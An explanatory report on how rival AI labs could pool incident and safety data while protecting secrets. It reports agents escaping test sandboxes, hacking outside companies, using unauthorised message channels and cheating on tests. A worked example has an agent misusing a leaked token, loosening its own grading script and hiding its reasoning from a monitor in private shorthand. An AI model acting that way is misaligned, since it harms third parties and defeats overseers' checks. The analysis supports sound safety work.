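# Pooling incident and safety data among rival AI labs without leaking secrets

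## Why rival AI labs would share safety data, and why they hold back

A handful of companies, commonly called labs and known in law as frontier developers, build the most capable AI models. Each lab tests its models for dangerous behaviour, records what goes wrong, and mostly keeps the records to itself. Pooling is any arrangement in which several labs contribute safety data and get something back from the combined data. Aviation and nuclear energy have pooled safety data for decades. AI labs are far fewer than airlines and compete largely on technical knowledge, so it is hard to publish anything useful about the group without revealing something about one lab.

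In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer.) OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for a way to pass the test. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

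The public first learned of the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from end to end, and that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company said so publicly on 21 July. One OpenAI team had seen agents using a message channel and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what that activity meant. OpenAI's own leaders had therefore missed the warning before anyone could ask whether to share it with other companies.

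OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. It also gave six days of on-site access to two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message channel and about 700 in the attack. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, could redact any non-public information, and excluded its own handling of the incident from their review.

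No reporting law brought the case to light. California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, within days, to search its own hacking tests for the same kind of escape. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had missed all three until then, and so had the two organisations it managed to reach. The announcement was useful even though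 the technical causes differed. OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw to get out, while Claude used an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open.

OpenAI's August account included other findings that would apply to rival labs. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel during the attack. The company's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Any lab that gives persistent agents tasks they can't solve, without monitoring them, has reason to worry about the same problem. But a warning doesn't guarantee that others will avoid it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began a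 hacking test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, and agents in that test also acted against real targets on the live internet.

### What there is to pool

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or an attack on one, caused harm or breached a safety or security limit, as in the Hugging Face break-in. A near miss could have become an incident but did no harm. For example, UK AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 test runs. The attempts failed, and AISI says it knows of no real-world harm (AISI technical paper, quoted in Willison, 2026).

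The line between the two is blurry. Arguably, an agent that acts outside its permitted scope has already breached a limit, which would make the AISI case an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both harmful events and near misses, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. It is just as unclear how to count cases. AISI says that its 19 cases came mostly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Three careful labs could record the same episode as 19 events, 10 or one, so a total across labs means little until they agree how to count.

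A safety evaluation result is usually a score or rate from a planned test of what a model can or will do, and it exists whether or not anything went wrong. AISI measured how often models cheated on its hacking tests by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

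### What one lab cannot learn alone

Some failures are so rare that a single lab may go a long time without seeing one. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a break-in, about one in 23,500. If that rate held at five labs that each ran 10,000 such tests, one lab would have a 35% chance of finding at least one case in its own records, and the five together would have an 88% chance. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but Anthropic's were not, since four of the six hit the same organisation in the same exercise. Counting three incidents instead of six runs lowers the chances to 19% and 65%, but increases the relative advantage of pooling.

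A pool can also reveal that several labs share one flaw. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests in May. The tests were run by Irregular, an outside firm that does security testing for several labs. According to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, an Irregular spokesperson attributed the case to the same security issues that had led to similar incidents with other labs' models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all had one. By comparing logs, labs could see that their failed tests involved the same supplier, which they could not tell from their own logs alone. But a pool can share only incidents that someone has noticed. Anthropic did not find its April case until July, so even a good pool running in the spring would have had nothing from Anthropic to pass on to Google before May.

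Sharing also gives each lab a baseline. A lab that knows only its own cheating rate of 12.6% cannot tell whether to be alarmed, and a comparison figure of 7.8% helps it judge. The comparison is fair only because one institute ran the tests and applied one definition of cheating. The baseline would be much weaker if each lab contributed figures from its own tests.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular. Their conflict-of-interest statement lists several recommendations that could bring the firm business, but it does not list sharing.

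### Three ways to build a pool

Labs can share reports directly or through a neutral body that all contributors trust to hold their raw data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, runs such an exchange under a voluntary agreement its members signed in March 2025.

Labs can instead report to a regulator, which publishes totals. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, comes close to this. Developers must report certain serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must send a report to the Legislature and the Governor (statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records act.

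In the last design, several labs' models take the same safety tests, and the labs receive a comparison or a combined result. The scores are sensitive, and sometimes the test questions are too, because a lab that knows the questions can train its model on them.

The designs differ most in who sees the raw data. A competitor may see it in the first, an official in the second, and whoever runs the tests in the third. But once a combined figure is published, the same arithmetic applies to all of them.

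### Why five is harder than five thousand

The number of possible contributors is very small. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members as of May 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list leaves out developers such as Z.ai, the Chinese company whose model Hugging Face used to analyse the break-in. California's law puts its heavier duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, as LexBlog explains. Few frontier developers earn that much, so the state's count is probably close to the Forum's, and five is a reasonable working number.

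Suppose five labs, A to E, recorded 4, 1, 7, 2 and 0 incidents in one quarter, and a neutral body publishes only the total, 14. Lab A can subtract its own 4 and learn that its four rivals had 10 between them. It doesn't yet know any single rival's figure, but it knows that none had more than 10. If A has also read in the press about C's seven incidents, it can work out that B, D and E had 3 between them. If it then finds out two of those three figures, it can calculate the last.

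If 5,000 hospitals report 14,000 accidents in total, a hospital that subtracts its own 4 learns that the other 4,999 had 13,996 between them, which tells it almost nothing about any one of them. To work out another hospital's figure, it would need the figures of the remaining 4,998, whereas Lab A needs only three other labs' figures. These labs are also among the companies that the press covers most closely.

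The problem is worse for rare events, where labs most need pooled data. Suppose each lab has a one-in-five chance of recording any incidents in a given quarter. The chance that all four of A's rivals recorded none is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In every such quarter, the published total equals A's own count, so A learns that every rival recorded zero.

When only two labs contribute to a total, anyone who knows one lab's count can subtract it to find the other's. The AISI test involved models from two labs. OpenAI later said that two of the 19 events involved its own model and that the rest came from "another lab", which it did not name. Any reader could work out that the other lab had 17. No secret was at stake, since AISI had published the figure and named the model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

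### What the labs are afraid of

The legal definition of a trade secret is narrower than companies often imply when they cite trade secrets to explain all their reluctance to share data. US federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. Telling a competitor that has no duty to keep the information confidential can end the protection. The definition fits a lab's training methods well but fits the number of accidents it had last quarter poorly, because a rival could not use that number to build anything.

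Labs that fear losing a competitive edge are mostly worried about revealing details, as the Hugging Face investigation shows. Wijk and colleagues included over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. For intellectual property reasons, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public report. It also removed some quantities, including part of the name that one agent had given itself. Safety staff at other labs often need the same details that competitors could use. According to The Decoder, one question METR wants such investigations to answer is whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. A full answer would help other labs avoid the fault, but it would also reveal how OpenAI trains its models.

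Labs also fear that sharing details will help attackers, a concern that has less to do with rivals. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had broken into, one of which it had not yet managed to contact. Attackers can follow a report of a working attack until somebody fixes the vulnerability, after which the report is much safer to circulate. Delaying reports therefore addresses much of this concern, but it does little for weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix, such as ways of talking a model out of its safeguards. Weaknesses common to several labs' models are the most useful to pool, but they would also do the most harm if leaked.

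Labs also fear supplying evidence against themselves. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that after the Hugging Face case, California's Attorney General announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI. A candid account written for other labs' engineers would be useful evidence in such inquiries. The Forum warns that if joining a sharing scheme exposes a company to reporting duties, the company will sensibly share less. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated from outside the labs, say that concern about discouraging labs from inviting researchers in affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

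Any of these fears, or plain embarrassment, could explain how Google handled the Gemini break-ins. Irregular told Google about them in late July, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google did not make them public then. Google confirmed them in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had the story.

Stripping technical detail out of a report reasonably addresses labs' fears about hackers and rival engineers, but it does almost nothing to reduce their commercial and legal risks. Lab E's exact count would be useless to a hacker and nearly useless to a rival's engineers, but it could be quite valuable to a rival's sales team, a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer, who can start a lawsuit from a number and a name.

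## Preparing an incident report: which details give a lab away

A report that leaves out the lab's name can still identify the lab through the model, tools or dates it mentions, or through its writing style. Someone at the lab has to decide which details to keep before submitting the report to a pool, and the details that would help other labs' engineers most are often the ones that identify the lab.

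*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what investigators need to reconstruct an incident involving an AI agent. The list includes the agent's messages and reasoning, the data it read and changed, the tools it had and those it used, the identity and permissions it worked under, and its exchanges with other agents. The paper covers attacks on agents, but the same list could serve when the agent itself causes the incident, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases. The paper separates the evidence a lab should log from the part it should disclose. The log should be nearly complete, because some of the information the agent was working from may be lost once the run ends. How much to disclose remains an open question.

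Suppose an engineer at Lab C, which recorded seven incidents in the five-lab example, writes this account for colleagues:

> On Tuesday 14 April we told Tamarin 4, running in our coding tool Bench with write access to the Quarry training cluster, to speed up a nightly evaluation job. It worked for 6 hours 40 minutes and made 212 tool calls. It found a service token in an old log, used it to open a session on a machine outside its sandbox, and lengthened the time limit in the script that grades its own work. Watchkeeper, our reasoning monitor, raised no alert because the model had begun writing its reasoning in a private shorthand. Priya Raman on the platform team noticed at 9:15 the next morning, when her job failed. We have found three similar cases in 48,000 Bench sessions since February.

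A tool call is one action that an agent takes through other software. A service token is a password that programs use, and a sandbox is the closed environment meant to contain the agent.

### What each field gives away

| Field | What a rival could infer | What a safety engineer needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Which launch, test or outage it coincided with, and so whose it was | Checking whether other labs had trouble in the same week |
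| Model | The lab itself, and perhaps the existence of an unreleased model | Repairing that model; judging how capable a model has to be to do this |
| Internal or external use | How far the lab relies on AI for its own research | Working out who was exposed and which safeguards applied |
| Agent permissions | How much the lab trusts its agents, and how it lays out its systems | Working out how far the agent could have gone |
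| Tools | Suppliers, in-house products and working methods | Finding the same weak point elsewhere |
| Logs | Machine names, code, the pace and scale of work | Putting events in order |
| Reasoning traces | The model's style, and signs of how the lab trained it | Telling a deliberate workaround from a blunder |
| Safeguard that failed | Where the lab's defences are thin | Checking an equivalent safeguard for the same hole |
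| Detection method | What the lab watches, and what it doesn't | Adding a check that would have caught the event |
| Number of similar events | How much trouble the lab is having | Telling a fluke from a pattern |
| Usage volume | How many customers the lab has, or how large its research effort is | Turning a count into a rate |

The exact model is the easiest of these details to leave out. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the location, whereas most forms collect only the model's name. But developers need those details to fix their own products. Lab A runs different models, so it can't use the fact that the incident involved Tamarin 4 rather than Tamarin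 4.1. A rough idea of how capable the model was would help it more.

Details of internal use are more sensitive, because rivals have few other ways to learn them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a competitor could use details of a model's family and of computing power to detect a new training run well before release. They also worry that other labs could speed up if they learn that a lab is shifting computing power to internal use. Some of their remedies would suit incident reports. For example, a lab can report only whether an agent typically runs without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Lab C's "6 hours 40 minutes" then becomes "hours", and engineers elsewhere lose almost no useful information.

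For permissions and tools, Pustozerova and colleagues would have labs record both what the design allowed and what the agent did. Other labs learn mostly from what the agent did. Lab A needs to know that an agent found a password in an old log and used it, but a full list of the tools in Bench mostly describes how Lab C works. The paper's list also includes authentication tokens, which should never leave the lab's own log because anyone who reads a token that still works can use it to get in.

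Charnock and colleagues say a lab can generally describe the training that shapes a model's behaviour without exposing a specific weakness, but can't do the same for safeguards meant to catch violations. The account above names a safeguard and explains how a model got past it. That explanation would be useful to every lab with a similar monitor, and also to anyone trying to get a model past one.

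### Why rates are the hard case

The useful figure is a rate, such as incidents per million sessions, because four escapes in 48,000 sessions require a very different response from four in 48 million. Lab C's rate is about 83 per million, counting the April case and the three like it.

Anyone who knows both Lab C's incident count and its rate can divide the count by the rate to get about 48,000 sessions, which shows how heavily the lab uses agents in its own work. For a product on public sale, the same calculation would reveal how much customers use it. Withholding the count gives only limited protection, because incident counts are small whole numbers. A rate of 83.3 per million fits one incident in 12,000 sessions, two in 24,000, three in 36,000 and so on, and a rival with a rough idea of Lab C's size can probably pick the right one.

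Wide bands hide a lab's usage better. If Lab C reports "one to four cases" and "50 to 150 per million", its usage could be between about 7,000 and 80,000 sessions, but an engineer still learns roughly how common the problem is.

Labs would also have to agree on a denominator for incident rates. A ten-second question and a seven-hour agent run each count as one session, though the agent run has far more chances to go wrong. Hours of agent activity would be a fairer denominator, but would let rivals infer more about a lab's computing power.

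A high count may mean only that a lab is good at detecting incidents, since a lab records only the ones it notices. Suppose Lab C had eight incidents and caught seven, while Lab E had ten and caught none. The published figures, 7 and 0, would make Lab E look safer even though it had more incidents. This is a realistic worry, given how late Anthropic found its April break-in. Publishing raw counts therefore penalizes the labs that look hardest. Charnock and colleagues cite a similar warning from METR, that pressure to publish could discourage labs from examining their own practices too closely.

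A lab can estimate how many incidents its monitoring misses by staging harmless violations. If it stages 20 and its monitors catch 14, it can infer that they catch about 70% of violations, and that seven recorded incidents mean about ten occurred. The estimate is rough because staged violations resemble the ones the lab already expects. The 70% figure is also sensitive, because attackers could use it to judge how often they would go undetected.

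Controlled tests avoid the denominator problem because the tester chooses the number of runs, so that number reveals nothing about the lab's business. The UK AI Security Institute could publish cheating rates for two labs' models without revealing how many people use either. But a rate from a hacking test is weak evidence of how often something goes wrong in ordinary use.

### Cleaning up the written account

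The free text needs its own procedure, which starts with deleting names. Lab C removes its own name, Priya Raman's and the model's, and engineers at other labs lose almost no useful information.

Removing names is not enough to hide which lab wrote a report. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used software to replace the names, places, dates and figures in transcripts of US companies' earnings calls with placeholders. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, still identified the company 66.88% of the time.

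Greve and Sablica (2025) give an example in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*. They blanked out the company and its executives in a 2015 call by the chipmaker AMD, but the text still mentioned a Financial Analyst Day on May 6 in New York. Many language models can identify AMD from those three details together. Statisticians call details that identify someone only in combination quasi-identifiers, and Lab C's account contains many of them.

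So the next step is to make dates and sizes less precise. "Tuesday 14 April" becomes "the second quarter" and "212 tool calls" becomes "many". The writer also removes the figure of 48,000 sessions and the phrase "since February", because that date could match the launch of one lab's tool. At this step the report starts to lose useful safety information. Exact dates and suppliers' names would let labs notice that they share a faulty supplier, as in the Irregular cases, but "an outside firm, second quarter" hides this.

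Next, Lab C replaces its in-house product names, which other labs don't need, with descriptions. Bench becomes "a coding tool", Quarry "a shared computing cluster" and Watchkeeper "a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning". If the token had leaked through an outside package that every lab uses, the package's name and version would be the most useful details in the report and wouldn't identify Lab C. The report should include them once the supplier has fixed the fault.

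Delaying release keeps readers from matching the report to that month's news, but it leaves other labs exposed for longer. A three-month delay to OpenAI's July announcement would have moved Anthropic's search of its own tests to October. Lab C could split the report, immediately sending everyone the short warning "check old logs for live tokens," which gives away very little, and releasing the account of the incident later.

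Finally, someone outside the lab tries to identify it using web access, a language model and the list of five contributors. If they succeed, the lab removes whatever tipped them off and they try again. Wu and colleagues automated a similar loop. A model masked the text, and a separate run tried to name the company and date. If it succeeded, the first model rewrote the wording and the test ran again, for up to three rounds. The share of companies that GPT-4o-mini could name fell from 66.88% to 9.04%. The same small model both guided the cleaning and tested the result, so a stronger one would probably have named more.

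One correct guess proves little, because a tester choosing among five labs will be right a fifth of the time by luck. Over 20 reports, a tester would get about four right by luck, and nine or more only about once in a hundred such tests. At 14 incidents a quarter, the five labs would need two quarters to collect 20 reports. The test will still tend to understate the risk, because an outside tester lacks the background knowledge of a rival that has hired Lab C's former staff.

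After all of this, Lab C's account might read:

> In the second quarter, a lab asked an AI agent with write access to a shared computing cluster to speed up an automated test. The agent worked for hours without human guidance. It used a password from an old log to reach a machine it was not permitted to access, and loosened a setting in the script that graded its work. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning raised no alert. A staff member noticed the next day. The lab has found a few similar cases.

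If outsiders associate private shorthand with one lab's models, a tester would use it to identify the lab at once, so Lab C cuts it from the report. That also removes the explanation for why the monitor raised no alarm. Of all the cuts, this one loses the most useful information, because every lab that relies on reading its models' reasoning needs to know that a model can write in a form the monitor misses. Lab C could still share that point separately, as a general warning that doesn't describe the incident.

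Wu and colleagues also measured how much predictive signal cleaning removes, though in financial text. They had a model read each transcript and score the risk that the company's credit rating would fall. With the original text, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade. That fell to 4.7 points after software masking and 4.9 after repeated rewriting, so the rewriting hid far more companies without losing more of the signal. In a separate test, keeping the numbers or the names of people and companies preserved more of the signal than keeping places or other details, which suggests that making sizes less precise causes some of the loss.

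### How aviation protects its reporters

Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes identifying details from the roughly 100,000 reports a year that pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics submit voluntarily. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates those people, funds the system but doesn't receive the raw reports.

Reporters put their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may ring the reporter with questions. Then they stamp the strip with the date and send it back, so NASA no longer holds the name. They also remove company names, and generalise or delete times and places that could identify someone. A record in the public database typically shows the month, a six-hour block of the day and "air carrier" in place of the airline. NASA passes on reports of accidents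 and crimes with the names attached.

Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, its published policy is to record the violation but impose no fine or suspension, provided that the person broke the rule inadvertently, reported it to NASA within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The returned strip is proof of the report.

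The European Union combines voluntary and mandatory reporting in aviation. Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation staff to report listed kinds of occurrence, normally within 72 hours, and bars national authorities from recording personal details in their databases. Subject to criminal law, states may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn of only through a report. Employers may not punish the reporter either, except for wilful misconduct or gross disregard of an obvious risk. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the regulation as evidence that mandatory reporting can be combined with lenient treatment, and suggest a similar approach for the EU's AI Act.

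Both schemes, however, protect individuals. NASA removes the airline's name mainly because it might help identify the pilot, who is one of a great many. An AI pool would have to hide the company itself, which is harder when there are only five. Neither scheme offers companies anything like the pilot's waiver, though legal exposure is one of the labs' main reasons for holding back.

NASA's order of work would be easier to adopt. Its analysts question the reporter before removing the reporter's name. If Lab C removes the identifying details from its own account before sending it, nobody outside the lab can ask what the shorthand looked like.

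### What language models can identify

NASA designed its procedure when it took a patient investigator to match a vague narrative to its source. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that an AI agent can now do similar work cheaply. They chose 338 Hacker News users who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, removed the identifying details from a summary of each user's posts, and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

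Removing names does little against such an agent. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 set-ups of different models on 822 artificial interviews, built from public facts about real people and stripped of direct identifiers. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. The paper then compared defences on 143 of the interviews in which at least one set-up had identified the person. Masking names lowered the average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. Ordinary phrasing gave people away, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years.

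Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, lowering the average to 34.2%, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Greve and Sablica propose a related method, which swaps dates and places between similar documents. Neither method suits incident reports, because a false detail could send engineers after the wrong fault, and five labs file too few reports for many good swaps.

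Those tests involved individuals. The closest test to a pool of labs is in a study of stock prices. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) removed the names from 400 summaries of company news and asked models to pick the right company from four of similar size in the same industry. Guessing from how often each company appears in the news would have scored 28%. Four commercial models scored between 62% and 74%, while an open model scored 32%. The commercial models may have seen some of the events in training. They would not have seen an incident that nobody had made public, so an attacker would have to rely on what outsiders know of each lab's tools and habits.

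Reasoning traces may also give a lab away by their style, because a model writes them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 labs, then asked other models which lab's model had written each one. Without a list of candidate labs, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight labs, no model they tested got above 35%, and the detectors attributed most texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude. The researchers did not test reasoning traces or logs, so the 98% may not apply to them, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all obvious contributors to a pool.

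Paraphrasing the traces helps only partly. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* that rewriting a model's text weakens its fingerprint, but a substantial part survives. The number of candidates also matters. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Sun and colleagues that matched chat responses to the right one of five sources 97% of the time.

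Writing style can also identify the engineer who writes the account. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 unpublished anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, and it identified the reviewer for 55% of them. It did best with people who had published a lot, as many safety researchers have. Having an AI rewrite the text gave only partial protection. If Lab C uses its own model for the rewriting, it may replace the engineer's style with the lab's. It would be safer for one model to rewrite every contributor's reports.

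### Why a list of five makes it easy

According to Lermen and colleagues, how hard it is to identify an author depends on the number of candidates and the chance that the author is among them. A pool of five labs is about as bad as possible on both, because there are only five candidates and the lab that wrote the report is one of them.

A detail is more likely to give a lab away when few labs share reports. Suppose a detail such as private shorthand is ten times as likely to appear in a report from Lab C as in one from any other given lab. If the five labs are otherwise equally likely, the chance that the report is Lab C's is 10/(10 + 4), or 71%. Lab A knows that it didn't write the report, so for Lab A the chance is 10/(10 + 3), or 77%. Among 5,000 companies, the chance would be 10/(10 + 4,999), about 0.2%.

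The chance that the author is on the list affects how far an attacker can trust a match. Lermen and colleagues express the share of an attacker's guesses that are right as

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of anonymous texts whose author is on the attacker's list. Of those texts, the attacker attributes a share T to the right person and a share W to the wrong one. F is the share of the remaining texts for which the attacker names someone anyway. Suppose T is 50% and W and F are both 5%. If only one text in a hundred has its author on the list, 9% of the attacker's guesses are right, and most of the wrong ones are false alarms about texts whose authors aren't on the list. But a pool usually publishes its membership, so π is 1. The false alarms then disappear, and 91% of the guesses are right with the same T and W.

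### Codes or free text

Because free text is so easy to trace, a lab could send codes instead. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend this for standardised reports, and give VERIS as an example. The telecoms company Verizon developed VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, for its yearly study of data breaches. It has a fixed list of options for who acted, what they did, which asset they affected, and whether the asset lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also has codes for how the victim found out and how long that took.

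In VERIS codes, Lab C's account would become roughly the use of stolen credentials on a server, with a loss of integrity, which an employee discovered within hours. The coded version has no writing style to recognise, and a neutral body can combine it with other labs' reports. But VERIS sorts actors into external, internal and partner, and an agent that leaves its sandbox on its own initiative fits none of these well. VERIS also has no code for the shorthand. A list of codes can record only the kinds of failure that someone anticipated, and many of the important ones in this field are new.

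Finer codes would tell engineers more, but they would again make labs easier to identify. Four fields with five options each allow 625 combinations. If each of the 14 incidents in the five-lab example were equally likely to have any combination, there would be an 86% chance that no two shared one. Every report would then be unique, and anyone who knew which lab worked in the way a report described could identify that lab. Two fields with three options each give only nine combinations, so a report would usually share its combination with another, but an engineer would learn very little from the codes. Some fields also identify a lab more easily than others. VERIS records the victim's number of employees in bands, which is harmless among thousands of companies but would immediately distinguish Amazon from Anthropic.

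Pustozerova and colleagues advise making categories coarse enough that each contains enough reports. With five contributors, the number of labs in each category matters more. Lab C filed half of the 14 reports, so all three reports in a category may come from Lab C. A rival could also pad a category with false reports of its own.

NASA's database contains both coded fields for searching and the reporter's cleaned-up narrative. Five labs could also record both, giving everyone a few coarse codes and showing the narrative only to engineers whom all the contributors have agreed to trust.

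## Choosing who holds the raw reports: the labs themselves or a neutral body

Lab C's cleaned-up account leaves out the private shorthand, the detail other labs most need. They can't learn from it unless somebody outside Lab C sees a fuller version. That could be engineers at the rival labs, bound by a contract, or the staff of a neutral body, who decide what to pass on. The largest AI labs have so far chosen the contract approach.

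### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's six members exchange information under a voluntary agreement, which the Forum announced on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers. It had also tried the easier step of alerting researchers at other firms to findings a member was publishing, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its safeguards) and OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

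The agreement covers three categories. "Vulnerabilities" are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data. "Threats" are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, along with information about who is behind them. "Capabilities of concern" are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon, hacking, or acting on its own.

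Recipients may use what they learn only for the nine purposes the Frontier Model Forum listed in May 2026: detecting threats, developing models safely, planning for incidents, testing models, strengthening safeguards, safety research, writing safety policies, monitoring, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. For example, a member could use jailbreaks shared by a rival to generate training data that closes a known safety gap.

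This protection is legal rather than statistical, so Lab A's engineers would see Lab C's actual jailbreak, with nothing rounded or blurred. That is why the exchange can be so useful. The contract also gives Lab A a duty of confidence, which helps Lab C keep its trade-secret protection. But Lab C can't inspect Lab A's training runs to check that Lab A is keeping to the nine purposes. Even if Lab C discovered a breach and a court awarded damages, Lab A's engineers would still know what they had read.

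The Forum has published little about the results. In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared material of the kinds the agreement covers, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It also reported that the exchange had helped the Forum write guidance and build test sets for prompts about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad ends. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. Neither update cites an outside check, and readers can't tell how much the six firms exchanged, whether one firm supplied most of it, or what anybody fixed as a result. The February update promised a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but in May the Forum still described that expansion as future work.

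The categories also fit accidents badly. Lab C's agent broke out of its sandbox without anyone attacking it, so the event isn't a "threat" as the Forum defines one. The closest match is probably model autonomy, under capabilities of concern. A badly configured test environment at an outside supplier, which seems to have affected several labs in 2026, has no obvious category. Yet the Forum argued in its May brief that voluntary sharing suits near misses and early warning signs better than mandatory reporting does.

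OpenAI and Anthropic had both been in the agreement for almost 16 months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own logs. The two firms may have exchanged details privately afterwards, but the public announcement was the useful warning.

### SAFE

A rival proposal would send the reports to a neutral body. On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The plan comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, and Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a body that would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish advice.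 Under the plan, no single company or part of the industry would control the body's findings.

Its definition of an incident is much closer to what happened in 2026 than the Forum's categories are. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any case where an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also have to report certain near misses. Believing that the environment was simulated would not excuse a member from reporting. Lab C's agent stayed inside the lab's own network, so its case would count only if it were one of the near misses the rules cover.

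Members would also have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Nvidia executive Justin Boitano compared the software that surrounds an agent and records its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder.

Members would send SAFE an initial confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their fixes within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Google learned of the Gemini break-ins in late July. Under SAFE's rules, it would have sent a confidential report by about 6 August, six weeks before it confirmed the break-ins publicly, and would probably have published a preliminary account by the end of August.

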